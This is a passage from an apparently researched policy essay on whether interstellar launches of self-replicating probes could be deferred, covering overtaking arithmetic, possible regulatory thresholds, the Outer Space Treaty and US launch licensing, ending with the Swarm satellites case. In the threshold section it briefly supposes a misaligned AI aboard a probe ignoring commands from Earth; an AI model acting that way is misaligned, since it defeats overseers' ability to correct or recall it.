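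Whether a later probe wins depends on speed, distance and the length of its delay. Let *d* be the distance in light-years, *v*₁ the speed of the earlier probe and *v*₂ the speed of the follower, both as shares of light speed, and let the follower leave *T* years later. The earlier probe takes *d*/*v*₁ years. The follower arrives *T* + *d*/*v*₂ years after the earlier departure. The follower therefore gets there first if

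*d*(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) > *T*

If we ignore the time needed to speed up and slow down, a probe travelling at 1% of light speed takes 1,000 years to reach a star 10 light-years away. A second probe that leaves 50 years later at 10% of light speed takes 100 years, so it arrives 850 years before the first. It would still arrive first if it left at any time in the first 900 years.

If the earlier probe travels at 50% of light speed, it arrives after 20 years. A follower that leaves 50 years later sets out 30 years after the probe arrives. Even at the speed of light, a follower would have to leave within ten years of the probe's launch to arrive as early.

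| Speed of earlier probe | Travel time over 10 light-years | Years a 10% follower can wait | Years a 50% follower can wait | Years a radio message can wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 years | 900 | 980 | 990 |
| 5% | 200 years | 100 | 180 | 190 |
| 10% | 100 years | 0 | 80 | 90 |
| 20% | 50 years | Cannot win | 30 | 40 |
| 50% | 20 years | Cannot win | 0 | 10 |
| 99% | 10 years | Cannot win | Cannot win | About 5 weeks |

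The last column shows how long after launch people on Earth can still send new orders that would reach the star before the probe does. Any craft sent to get there first would also have to leave within that time, since nothing travels faster than light.

The farther away the destination, the larger the head start a faster probe can overcome. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away. A probe that flies there at 99% of light speed can leave more than 25,000 years after one that flies at 98% and still arrive first. Fast probes to nearby stars are therefore the launches that nobody can correct soon. A hasty first wave to other galaxies matters less if a later wave can be even slightly faster.

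Overtaking has practical limits that the formula leaves out. The follower must know where the earlier probe went and be able to hold the system once it arrives, so it must itself be a kind of settlement. A government that sent a thousand slow probes would need a thousand followers to undo the mistake. A follower that arrives second could still prevent further spread if the earlier probe copies itself slowly, as Freitas's would. But the follower would be attacking an established settlement, whose defenders would probably have the advantage.

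### Why slow launches may never happen

Travellers on a slow mission may arrive to find that later departures have beaten them. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) calls this the "incessant obsolescence postulate", which holds that for any interstellar probe, one launched later will arrive sooner and with newer equipment. The paper lists the postulate as one of several obstacles to interstellar missions, but adds that the postulate will eventually stop being true.

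Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, worked out when a traveller should leave to arrive as early as possible. If achievable speed grows at a steady rate, waiting a year at first shortens the journey by more than a year. The reduction shrinks as journeys get shorter, and at some date it falls below one year. A traveller who leaves on that date arrives before anyone who leaves earlier or later. Kennedy's example was Barnard's Star, with growth of 1.4% a year. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result that the best time to leave is in about 635 years, when the trip will take 145 years.

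Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, gives a total of 712 years for the same calculation, whereas Kennedy's two figures add up to 780. In the model, a trip that leaves at the best departure date always takes 1/ln(1 + *r*) years, where *r* is the yearly growth in speed. Growth of 1.4% gives 72 years and growth of 0.7% gives about 144. Kennedy's journey time of 145 years therefore fits if the 1.4% is growth in energy, because speed rises only with the square root of energy and so grows about half as fast.

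Heller, an astrophysicist at the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research, thinks speeds have grown much faster. He drew an exponential curve from a steam locomotive that ran at about one metre per second in 1804 to Voyager 1, which was travelling at 17 kilometres per second in 2015. Speed along that curve rises by 4.72% a year and doubles every 15 years. At that rate, waiting a year shortens a 100-year journey by about 4.6 years but a 22-year journey by only one year. Waiting therefore doesn't bring an earlier arrival if the trip already takes less than about 22 years. If it takes 100 years today, the best plan is to wait 33 years and arrive in year 55.

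Near light speed this simple curve fails, because more energy adds less and less speed. Heller corrected for that by letting the probe's kinetic energy grow instead. He found that travellers to Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light-years away, should stop waiting once they can fly at 19.6% of light speed. The figure is higher for stars farther away.

| Star | Distance (light-years) | Speed at which waiting stops helping |
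|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri | 4.3 | 20% of light speed |
| Sirius | 8.6 | 36% |
| Epsilon Eridani | 10.5 | 42% |
| Tau Ceti | 11.9 | 46% |
| 70 Ophiuchi | 16.6 | 57% |

A deferral would be easier to enforce while probes are slower than the speeds in the table. Settlers who want to arrive first then have their own reason to wait, since faster probes launched later could overtake them. Once probes can reach those speeds, later launches can no longer overtake earlier ones, and settlers who wait would lose the race. A restriction would therefore face its strongest resistance at about the time it began to matter.

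On Heller's growth curve, probes would reach 1% of light speed around 2127 and 20% in 2191. He warns that small changes in the growth rate would shift these dates a great deal, and that new technology has produced jumps in speed before. Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to push gram-sized sails to 20% of light speed with lasers, aimed to fly in about 2040, some 150 years ahead of the trend.

An intelligence explosion could produce a larger jump. In a passage reproduced on Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight, Kennedy argues against counting on one. He describes overall growth as the sum of many connected sectors, so a discovery in one is unlikely to change the total much, and he concludes that postponing a trip in the hope of a breakthrough is irrational. This argument is reasonable when the hope is for a better engine, but it is much weaker against AI that speeds up research in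 most sectors at once, because overall growth would then be faster. If AI does that, faster probes launched later will almost certainly overtake a slow probe launched today, and the period in which launches are slow enough to correct could be very short.

### What a threshold could rest on

A restriction on every craft that leaves the solar system would be simple to write, but it would also cover harmless scientific missions. A narrower rule would have to identify dangerous launches by some feature, and the obvious candidates are speed, self-replication, the AI on board and the ability to take orders from Earth.

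Speed is the easiest to put a number on. i4is, the Initiative for Interstellar Studies, calculates that reaching the nearest star in roughly a century takes more than 3% of light speed, so slower probes leave generations to respond. The overtaking formula gives a more exact limit, but it requires a guess at how long AI governance will take to become stable. Suppose it takes 50 years and followers can then fly at 50% of light speed. They could overtake an earlier probe to Alpha Centauri if it travelled below about 7% of light speed, and a probe to a star 10 light-years away if it travelled below about 14%. If governance took only 20 years, those limits would rise to about 15% and 25%.

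A speed limit alone, though, would forbid some launches that can't settle anything and allow some that can. A Starshot sail would be far over the limit, but it has no brakes and would fly past its target within hours. A slow self-replicating probe would be under the limit, and overtaking it would still take a deliberate and expensive effort. Mass is no better as a test, because the sail weighs about 10 grams and the payload that Armstrong and Sandberg imagined for settling a galaxy weighs 30 grams.

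To settle a nearby star, a probe has to stop there, and to spread further it has to build from local material. Self-replication is therefore a better test than speed, but it comes in degrees. Borgue and Hein's probe would depend on microchips from Earth, so the probe and its copies could not keep replicating once the chips ran out. A sensible test would be whether the machine could ever make all its own essential parts. Inspectors would have to judge this from the equipment and software together, because general-purpose robots might become a self-replicating factory after receiving one long radio message.

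A rule against AI on board would forbid every interstellar probe, since none can do without it. The AI's capabilities matter more than its presence. A system that carries out a fixed science plan is a much smaller risk than one that could design new machinery when it arrived. The second kind could also work out how to replicate, so a test for self-replication that didn't cover the AI would miss it.

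80,000 Hours tentatively suggests that states agree to require uncrewed missions to be able to respond to messages from Earth. The requirement would be cheap, and it would let a cautious government correct an honest mistake. It would be weak protection against a misaligned AI, which could ignore the message, and copies of the probe might lack a working receiver. It would also give great power to whoever controls the transmitter, so states would have to decide in advance whose orders the probes should follow.

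The most defensible threshold would therefore cover any probe that can both stop at another star and build a complete copy of itself there without supplies from Earth, whatever the mission's stated purpose. How strict the rules are would then depend on the probe's speed and whether it can be commanded after launch. Regulators might conditionally approve a slow, commandable probe, because people would have decades to change the plan. For a probe travelling at half the speed of light, the decision to launch would be effectively final.

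Even this threshold leaves a gap inside the solar system. A company could send a seed factory to an asteroid, let it grow, and build interstellar probes there without launching anything more from Earth. A rule that covered only departures for other stars would not apply until the factory was already running, far from any launch site a government controls. The test for self-replication would therefore also have to apply to cargo bound for the asteroids, the Moon and Mercury, which would cover missions that many states and companies will want to fly for ordinary commercial reasons.

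## State responsibility for private spacecraft under the Outer Space Treaty

Companies now account for about 70% of the world's rocket launches, according to *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), a blog post by the law professor Jack Wright Nelson. A deferral that applied only to governments would therefore miss most launches. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments already answer internationally for what private firms do in space, a rule lawyers call state responsibility.

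Secure World Foundation (2025) counts 116 parties to the treaty. They include the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and France, as well as smaller launching states such as New Zealand and North Korea. Iran, which also launches satellites, has signed the treaty but not ratified it. The treaty does not forbid sending a probe out of the solar system, so the question is whether governments could use the treaty to hold one back, and whether it would ever require them to.

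### The duty to authorise and supervise

Under Article VI, states "shall bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out (United Nations, 2002). States must also ensure that these activities comply with the treaty. The article also says that the activities of non-governmental entities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party".

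The wording is a Cold War compromise. According to von der Dunk (2011), in *The Origins of Authorisation*, the Soviet Union wanted no private companies in space, while the United States wanted to keep that option open. The Soviet Union accepted private companies on condition that some state would always be responsible for private activity there. This goes further than ordinary international law, under which a state is responsible for a company's conduct only if it directs the company or fails to take reasonable care.

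A government therefore clearly has the right to refuse a private probe without a new treaty. *Scoping National Space Law* (von der Dunk, 2019) treats a complete ban on private space activity as one of the options open to a state. Soviet lawyers quoted by Völkerrechtsblog similarly called a state's decision to permit private companies "its internal affair". A government may still have to follow fair procedures under its own law. An article in SpaceNews compares permission to operate in space to a driving licence, which a state can revoke only with due process.

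Article VI has no equivalent check on governments. If China or the United States built a self-replicating probe in a state laboratory, nobody else would have to authorise or supervise it. The government would be responsible for the probe, but only the treaty's other articles would limit what it could do.

### Grounds for refusing a launch

A state can have the power to refuse a launch without having a duty to do so. Article VI requires a state to ensure that its companies comply with the treaty, so a duty to refuse would have to come from something the treaty requires or forbids.

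Article II bars "national appropriation" of outer space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. A state would break this rule if it sent probes to claim a star, but not if it launched them without making a claim. A company that mined a distant moon to copy its probe could also cite laws that the United States passed in 2015 and Luxembourg in 2017, which let companies own the resources they extract. Sandler (2025) notes in *Governing Outer Space* that some states and legal scholars think those laws break the treaty, and that no forum exists to settle the disagreement. Under Article VIII, being in space does not affect the ownership of objects "constructed on a celestial body", so the company would presumably own its factory and every copy of the probe, even if nobody could own the moon.

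Article I says that states must explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". Supporters of deferral could argue that a launch with irreversible risks for everyone fails this standard, but supporters of settlement could cite the same words to argue the opposite. The phrase gives licensing officials no test to apply.

Article III requires states to follow international law in space, including the Charter of the United Nations. The article currently gives states no reason to refuse to authorize a probe. But if the Security Council, whose decisions can bind all UN members, restricted such launches, the restriction would apply in space as well. Any of the Council's five permanent members could veto such a restriction.

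Article VII makes a state liable for damage caused by a space object if the state launches the object or procures its launch, or if the launch uses the state's territory or facility. The Liability Convention of 1972 calls these states "launching States". They must pay for damage on the ground whether or not they were careless, but for damage in space only if someone was at fault. The convention defines damage as death, injury or loss of property, which doesn't include a rival's lost chance to settle a star. Liability therefore gives governments a good reason to worry about a rocket falling on a town, but very little reason to worry about what a probe does at another star.

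A state's most promising ground for refusing to authorise a launch is Article VI's requirement of "continuing supervision". Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it however far it travels in space. But orders to a probe at another star would take years to arrive, and The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* argues that with long delays jurisdiction "begins to decay with distance". If a state cannot supervise a probe after launch, it arguably cannot lawfully authorise the launch.

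*US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity* (Montgomery, 2018) describes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, reviewed a nuclear-powered space tug proposed by the company INTRASPACE in 1999. The FAA found that no government agency would have continuing control over the tug in orbit, and did not clear it for launch. In 2016, the FAA cleared a lunar lander from the company Moon Express because it could enforce the promises in the company's application. Enforceable promises are a reasonable way to supervise a lander on the Moon. They would be much less useful for a probe that chose its own actions at another star, since officials could punish the company but could not correct the probe.

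Self-replication makes supervision even harder. Article VIII covers a registered "object launched into outer space", and Article VII covers damage from launched objects and their parts. A copy that a probe builds from asteroid rock was not launched from Earth, so it is unclear whether it counts as a launched object or which state would have jurisdiction over it.

This argument would help a government that wanted to refuse, but it probably would not force an unwilling one to refuse. Montgomery, a space lawyer, points out in her 2017 testimony to the US Senate that some agencies supervise daily, some inspect once a year and some inspect only after an accident. A government that wanted to approve a mission could count reports that arrive decades late as "continuing supervision". A very strict reading of that phrase would also stop harmless fly-by missions that could not receive new orders.

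### The dispute over private parties

Lawyers disagree about how much private activity Article VI covers. The leading interpretation is Bin Cheng's, and *Interpretation as Creation* (Stotler 2025) reconstructs his reasoning. Many treaties oblige states to "ensure" that private parties behave, which normally requires only reasonable care. Article VI makes states responsible for assuring that national activities comply with the treaty, but also for the activities themselves. Cheng concluded that this added responsibility must make states directly responsible for private missions. He argued that if "national activities" meant only a state's own activities, the words about non-governmental entities would add nothing to existing law.

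The Canadian diplomat Curtis Schmeichel reads "national activities" as the activities of the nation itself. He notes that Article II uses "national" for acts of states, while Article IX uses "nationals" for a state's citizens and companies. He also doubts that states would change international law dramatically in a treaty of basic principles, with hardly any discussion of the sentence that did so.

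Stotler considers both readings legally arguable. Later state practice favours Cheng's. Von der Dunk's survey of the space laws of 28 states found that nearly all of them claim authority over private space activities conducted from their territory or by their nationals. If Schmeichel is right, a state's duty to ensure compliance might not extend to a purely private mission. This matters less for deferral, because the sentence requiring authorisation covers private missions on either reading. Nelson adds that a state cannot lawfully authorise a company to do what the treaty forbids the state to do.

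The more practical dispute is whether officials can use Article VI against a company when their legislature has passed no law on the subject. Montgomery (2017), in *Testimony of Laura Montgomery*, says they cannot, at least in the United States. She argues that the treaty does not forbid unauthorised private activity, and that each country may decide which activities need permission. For example, she says that if Congress has not decided that playing the harp on the Moon needs supervision, the FAA should not stop a harpist from going there to play.

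Montgomery's main legal argument is that Article VI is not self-executing, which means that American officials cannot enforce it until Congress passes a law to implement it. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in 1829 and applied it in 2008 in *Medellín v. Texas*, where the President had tried to make state courts obey a judgment of the International Court of Justice. The Court ruled that he could not, because the relevant article of the UN Charter was only a promise of future action by the United States, and Congress had not turned it into domestic law. Montgomery reads "shall require authorization" in the same way. Other 2017 testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee made a similar argument, and added that failing to authorise or supervise a company merely increases a country's risk of having to pay for damage.

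Montgomery's argument is stronger on American law than on the treaty. The treaty's sentence on authorisation covers "the activities of non-governmental entities" without exception. If each state could decide which activities count, it could exempt all of them, and the requirement would have no effect. The harp example is a good reason to keep the paperwork light for trivial activities, but a self-replicating probe is clearly not trivial. Montgomery states in her 2018 paper that she is not analysing what the United States owes other countries. On that point, Aoki, Jah and Hobe, writing for the International Institute of Space Law, give the usual view that a country is responsible for its citizens' wrongful acts in space whatever its own space law contains.

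Both sides could therefore be right, because American officials might have no power to stop a probe even if letting it launch would break the treaty. A deferral that rests on Article VI needs a domestic law in every launching country whose constitution does not let officials enforce the treaty without one. In the United States, such a law would also have to overcome Montgomery's proposal that Congress forbid agencies from refusing access to space on the basis of Article VI.

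### Article I and bans on other states

Article I makes outer space "free for exploration and use by all States without discrimination of any kind", so one state cannot lawfully impose a ban on the rest. If the United States announced that nobody could launch interstellar probes, China would have no duty to comply. If the United States then disabled a Chinese probe, it would interfere with an object under Chinese jurisdiction and might also breach the UN Charter's rules on force. A group of advanced countries that exempted its own probes while forbidding everyone else's would also face the objection that its ban was discriminatory.

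Article I does not stop a state from restraining itself. The freedom it grants belongs to states, which need not use it, and a company cannot claim it against its own government. States can also agree to give up particular uses of space, as they did when they banned nuclear weapons in orbit in Article IV. Article I also does not oblige a country with large rockets to sell launches to foreigners. Its government could refuse to carry any probe that might replicate and still respect other states' freedom to build their own rockets.

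Article I allows a voluntary deferral of space settlement, including one that the leading launching states adopt together and encourage others to join. It gives those states no right to enforce the deferral against a state that has not joined.

### One probe and three states

A private mission may involve several countries, but Article VI requires "the appropriate State Party", in the singular, to authorise it. The 1963 UN declaration from which the article comes used the phrase "the State concerned", which fairly plainly meant whichever state was responsible. Von der Dunk records several proposals for which state is the appropriate one, including the launching state and the state most closely involved. He finds that in practice every state with a licensing law has considered itself an appropriate one.

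Suppose a company incorporated in state A launches a probe from state B for a company in state C that owns the probe and paid for the launch.

| State | Connection | Duty under Article VI | Liable as a launching state? | How it could stop the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Home of the launch company | Authorise and supervise the launch | Yes, if a private launch counts as the state's | Forbid its company to launch, even from abroad |
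| B | Site of the launch | Authorise and supervise the launch | Yes, because the launch uses its territory | Refuse permission at the launch site |
| C | Home of the probe's owner | Authorise and supervise what the probe does in space | Yes, if a private purchase counts as the state's | Forbid its company to own or operate the probe |

The fourth column includes conditions because lawyers disagree over whether a state "launches" or "procures" a launch when one of its companies does. B is liable either way. If the probe hits someone's house on the way up, the victim's government can claim the full sum from any launching state, and the launching states can divide the cost among themselves.

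Only a launching state can register the probe, and if there are several, they must agree on which one will. If private purchases do not count, C cannot register the probe, although its own company operates it, and formal jurisdiction would go to A or B. Von der Dunk warns that B is in an awkward position in any case, because it stays liable indefinitely but loses its legal authority over the object once a foreign operator takes control. He suggests that a state in B's position insist on registering the object itself. For an interstellar probe, this would preserve B's legal authority, but B could not use it in practice if the probe did not accept commands.

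Any of the three governments could refuse to authorise the mission, but the company could then change its partners, launch site or place of incorporation. International guidance also works against a deferral. A 2013 General Assembly resolution advises states to authorise their nationals' activities abroad but, if another state is already exercising jurisdiction, to consider "forbearing from duplicative requirements". This is sensible for an ordinary satellite, but for a self-replicating probe it would encourage A and C to rely on B's licence, even if B had assessed only the rocket's safety.

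Two variations would leave even fewer governments involved. A company could launch from a ship on the high seas, as the Sea Launch consortium did, so that no state would have territorial authority over the launch. Or a company in a fourth state, D, could buy the probe after it reached orbit. D would be responsible for the probe's later activities, but it would not be a launching state, so it could not register the probe and would not be liable under Article VII. A seed factory launched as mining equipment could be sold this way before anyone repurposed it. Article XII, the treaty's inspection rule, would help a little. It opens installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visits from other parties, on reasonable notice and on a basis of reciprocity, but it does not cover a probe in open space or still on the launch pad.

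### Routes to a binding rule

The treaty gives each government enough authority to defer its own country's private launches. A common rule across countries would need a further step, and the available options require different parties to agree.

| Route | Who must agree | Effect on states | Main weakness for a deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | A majority of UN members | Recommends, without binding anyone | A state can ignore it when waiting becomes costly |
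| Shared interpretation | The parties to the treaty, by consensus | Guides how all parties read their existing duties | It can clarify the treaty's words but not add a new ban |
| Amendment under Article XV | A majority of the parties | Binds only the parties that accept it | A launching state can decline |
| Protocol on this subject alone | The states that join | Binds those states | A launching state can stay out |
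| New general space treaty | The states that join | Binds those states | It reopens every other dispute about space |

A resolution is the easiest to get and may be more useful than it looks. In October 1963 the General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and little more than three years later the Outer Space Treaty made that request binding in Article IV. The December 1963 declaration also became treaty law, supplying nearly all the wording of Article VI. In both cases the two superpowers already wanted a treaty. Voluntary rules without that support have done less well. In 2019 the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space agreed guidelines on matters such as space debris, and officials at several national space agencies told Sandler that they weigh costs and benefits when deciding whether to follow them. A leading state could give up far more by deferring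 settlement than it does by limiting space debris.

The parties to the Outer Space Treaty could make better use of Article VI by agreeing that "continuing supervision" requires the ability to command a probe and any copies it makes, and that no state may authorise a mission that fails this test. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of later agreements between its parties about its meaning. Because such an agreement would not formally amend the treaty, the US Senate would not have to approve it. If Montgomery is right, though, Congress would still have to pass a law before American officials could enforce the new reading against a company.

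Sandler suggests creating a regular conference of the treaty's parties to adopt interpretations of it. Many environmental treaties have one, and a 2025 International Court of Justice opinion on climate change supports the view that these conferences' decisions can count as agreements on a treaty's meaning. His proposed agenda includes guidance on what continuing supervision means for autonomous spacecraft. The existing UN committee is a poor substitute because its resolutions are only recommendations and its membership differs from the treaty's. Secure World Foundation found that 18 committee members had not joined the treaty and that 30 parties to the treaty were not on the committee.

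"Supervision" can plausibly be read to require that someone can command a probe, but a rule that nobody may settle other stars until AI is under reliable control would be a new prohibition rather than an interpretation, and any party could object to it. A single government cannot rewrite the treaty by declaring what it means. For example, the UK government, one of the three governments that keep the treaty's official records, lists a French objection from January 2025 to an interpretation by Colombia.

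The full deferral would therefore need an amendment or a protocol. An amendment takes effect once a majority of parties accept it, currently 59 states, but it binds only those that have accepted it. It could therefore enter into force with the support of 59 states that have no rockets, without affecting any launches. A protocol could avoid this by naming the states whose ratification it requires. The 1967 treaty needed only five ratifications, but those had to include the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and it was in force within nine months. A narrow protocol would also avoid the difficulty of negotiating a general treaty, which Sandler describes as "all-or-nothing" because some states want arms control, others want property rights or a share of mining revenue, and each can hold up the rest.

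Article XVI limits any rule that depends on the treaty itself, whether an interpretation or an amendment, because a party can withdraw by giving written notice, and its withdrawal takes effect one year later. Other governments would have a year's warning, but that might be too short for them to respond if AI had made probes quick to build. Withdrawal would also be conspicuous, and the state would lose the treaty's protections, so a government that wanted to launch might prefer to stay in and claim that its probe complied. The United States and Luxembourg took roughly this approach to Article II when they legalised private ownership of extracted resources.

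UN talks on space resources are under way but have not yet produced a rule. The legal subcommittee of the UN's space committee has a working group on the subject, and *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, a 2026 UN transcript, shows the chair making time for the group's first meeting of that session. 80,000 Hours describes the group as slow-moving. The group covers the extraction and use of resources in space, not interstellar travel, and anything it recommends through the committee would be voluntary. But a self-replicating machine has to mine, so rules on mining could apply to it long before any rule on interstellar travel exists. If states agreed to review mining equipment before launch, their officials could also ask whether it could copy itself.

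## National launch licences and their gaps

A government that wanted to defer settlement would probably start with the licences it already issues. An American company launching a self-replicating interstellar probe from Florida would need a launch licence from the FAA and a radio licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), plus export permits if any hardware or designs went abroad. None of these clearly covers what the probe does once it is in space.

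### The payload review

The FAA licenses launches by American citizens anywhere and launches by anyone from American territory, according to the Federal Register. Since March 2026, it has handled all of them under a single set of rules, Part 450 (FAA, 2026). It also reviews the payload for each licence.

*Payload review and determination*, a section of the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, sets out the FAA's test for payloads. The payload's owner must hold every other licence it needs. The launch must not jeopardise public health and safety, the safety of property, national security, foreign policy interests or the international obligations of the United States. The FAA consults the Defense Department on security and the State Department on foreign policy and treaties.

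Public safety is a weak reason to refuse a licence, because a probe that leaves without an accident endangers nobody on the ground. The other legal reasons for refusal are broader. If the United States and China announced a joint pause on settlement launches, even one with no legal force, the State Department could advise that a private launch would damage US foreign policy, and the FAA could then refuse the licence without any new statute. A treaty would strengthen the case for refusal, since the launch would breach an international obligation.

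Without some kind of agreement, a refusal would probably have to rest on national security. Officials could argue that a machine nobody can recall, run by an AI nobody can fully check, threatens the country. The company would reply that the rule concerns harm from the launch, and that copies built at another star decades later are too remote to count. No court has settled the point. The FAA's 1999 decision on the INTRASPACE tug is the nearest precedent, but it relied on Article VI, which Montgomery thinks officials cannot enforce without a statute. Since 2024, American judges also haven't had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, which helps the company.

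A refusal also depends on officials knowing what the payload can do. The eCFR rule requires applicants to describe the payload's function, size, weight and composition, any foreign ownership and encryption, its intended operations and its planned disposal. The list does not include self-replication or the goals of any AI aboard. But the FAA may demand any other information it needs to apply the test, so it could start asking about both without changing the rule. This is probably the easiest step towards a deferral that the United States could take. It would not stop an asteroid-mining company that answered truthfully and changed its plans after launch.

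A separate eCFR provision requires the FAA to evaluate radioactive material case by case. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission-braked probe would need this approval, but a solar-powered seed factory would not. Payloads that the US government owns or operates, such as military or NASA probes, are exempt from the payload review.

The FAA is under orders to approve launches faster. Inman, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, report that the White House, in its August 2026 space transportation policy, expects more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030. In July the FAA proposed waiving requirements under 13 environmental laws for launch licences, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026). Environmental reviews would rarely consider effects around other stars, but they let opponents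 comment and sue. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, reports that a broader licensing overhaul will follow in 2027. The FAA could use it to add a question about self-replication, or to narrow the grounds on which it can refuse a payload.

### Radio licences and export control

The FCC has a smaller role. In 2026 it gave the company Reflect Orbital a two-year authorisation for Earendil-1, a demonstration satellite meant to reflect sunlight towards Earth. Objectors warned of harm to astronomy, wildlife and aviation. According to Morgan Lewis, the FCC held that many of these concerns were outside its authority, which covers matters such as spectrum use and orbital debris. The FCC is therefore unlikely to assess what a probe builds at Barnard's Star.

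The radio licence can still stop a launch indirectly, because the FAA will not clear a payload whose owner lacks a required licence. If the FCC refused to license a probe because of debris, the probe could not fly on an FAA-licensed rocket. A probe that never used radio would avoid the FCC entirely. 80,000 Hours suggests that probes be able to take orders from Earth. This would have the side benefit that anyone sending the orders from American soil would need a licence to transmit.

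The State Department controls exports of rockets and military spacecraft, and the Commerce Department controls exports of most commercial satellites. Shipping a probe to a foreign launch site counts as exporting it, and so does sending its designs to a foreign engineer. Under the federal launch statute, however, launching something into space does not count as an export. Export officials could therefore stop a company from taking its probe to India, but they have no authority over a launch from Florida.

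Self-replicating machinery has no category of its own on the US export control lists. The executive branch writes those lists and could add one without Congress, as the Commerce Department did for advanced AI chips in 2022. A new category would slow the spread of seed-factory technology to countries that had not joined a deferral, but it would not stop them from developing their own.

### The missing licence

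American regulators lose most of their authority over the probe once the rocket releases it. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026), manufacturing in orbit, satellite servicing, lunar operations and private space stations "all fall outside of the existing legislative authorities". A probe that mines a moon to copy itself also falls outside them.

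| Step | Who decides | Could officials hold back a self-replicating probe now? | What would need a new statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload review | FAA, advised by Defense and State | Probably, with an international agreement or a security finding | A ban that needs neither |
| Radio licence | FCC | Only on grounds such as interference or debris | Power to judge the mission itself |
| Export permit | State or Commerce | Yes, if hardware or designs go abroad | Control over launches from US soil |
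| Conduct in space | No agency clearly | No | A compulsory licence |
| Government probe | The President | Yes, by order | A ban that binds the President |

The rows marked "yes" or "probably" depend on the executive branch, so one president could set up a deferral quickly and the next could end it just as quickly.

### Mission authorization at the end of 2026

American lawyers call the missing permission "mission authorization", and Congress has failed to create it for more than a decade. *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026), from the news site SpacePolicyOnline, describes the history. A 2015 law required the Obama administration to submit a plan, and its plan gave the job to the Transportation Department. Republicans in Congress preferred the Commerce Department, and their bill nearly passed in 2018. The Biden administration sent its own proposal in 2023,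 just as a House committee was about to take up a very different bill, and the effort stalled again.

President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry* (White House, August 2025) gave the Secretary of Commerce 150 days to propose a process for missions that existing rules do not clearly govern. The Office of Space Commerce published a draft in December 2025 and a fuller version in March 2026, proposing a voluntary "Space Commerce Certification". A company would send one application to the Office, which would pass it to the Defense and State Departments, NASA, the FAA and the FCC.

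The Office would have to approve the mission within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagreed, unless it found one of four grounds for denial:

- the company probably would not keep its commitments
- the mission could harm national security
- it could break international obligations or damage foreign relations
- it could endanger public safety or other operations in space

Even then, the Office could deny certification only if no condition would fix the problem.

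An agency that objected would have to show that the risk was specific and compelling, that its proposed condition or denial would work, and that no less restrictive measure would do. Supporters of a deferral would find this standard very hard to meet, because much of their case is about what billions of settlements might do or what an AI might want in a thousand years, and under the proposal "generalized concerns" cannot block a certificate on their own. A company could also argue that denial would not work because a rival abroad would launch anyway. A treaty would again be the simplest answer, because breaking it is a specific ground for denial.

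More usefully, the application would require a company to state when its operations will end, and a self-replicating probe has no obvious end date. The company would also have to report material changes in its plans, which might catch a mining company that turned to building probes. But the Office expects to supervise mainly through light measures such as periodic statements, and companies can keep to the older licences instead of applying.

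The proposal could even weaken the government's strongest current tool. Under it, the FAA would accept the certificate in place of its own payload review on national security, foreign policy and international obligations, and keep only the safety review. If the FAA agreed, a process that presumes approval would replace the step at which officials could most plausibly refuse a probe today.

In August 2026 the Office invited companies to join a pilot, and in November it chose four participants and published a draft application form, according to its *Space Commerce Certification* page. The law firm K&L Gates says in *Office of Space Commerce Opens Pilot for Novel Space Mission Authorizations* (2026) that a certificate issued in the pilot has no direct legal effect. The Office's director, Taylor Jordan, conceded at a House hearing in July that fully closing the gap may require a statute, as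 Morgan Lewis reports in *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions* (2026). The law firm Adams and Reese argues in *Cleared for Launch* that the scheme appears to bypass the usual federal rulemaking procedure. A company that was refused approval could raise this point in court.

### The Swarm satellites

A licence refusal did not stop Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, from launching its satellites. Swarm had asked the FCC for permission to operate four experimental communications satellites called SpaceBEEs, each a quarter of the size of a standard one-unit cubesat, which is a cube ten centimetres across. Gizmodo reports that the FCC refused because the satellites were smaller than the US tracking network could routinely detect, so other operators might not know where they were.

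Swarm applied again with larger satellites. In January 2018, weeks after the refusal, it launched the small ones anyway on an Indian government rocket. The rocket's manifest listed four SpaceBEEs. *Swarm to pay $900,000 fine for launching satellites* (TelecomLead) reports that Swarm sent signals between the satellites and ground stations in Georgia for more than a week. Fortune (2018) called Swarm the first company to launch satellites without authorisation from any government regulator.

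According to the FCC's order settling the case, Swarm admitted the launch only after the FCC had discovered it. In December 2018 the company agreed to pay $900,000, follow a five-year compliance plan, and report its launches in advance for three years. FCC commissioner Michael O'Rielly wrote that the penalty was "probably not significant enough to deter" others (quoted in Via Satellite, 2019). By then the FCC had authorised another Swarm launch. SpaceX bought Swarm in 2021.

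The FAA never reviewed the SpaceBEEs, because an Indian rocket launching from India needs no American licence. The FCC could fine Swarm because it was an American company that used radio, some of it from American soil. The FCC would have had nothing to enforce against a foreign probe company that used no radio. The fine also came eleven months after the launch. That delay is tolerable for tiny satellites in low orbit, which eventually fall and burn up, but a probe travelling at half the speed of light would be nearly half a light-year away by then.

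### Licensing elsewhere

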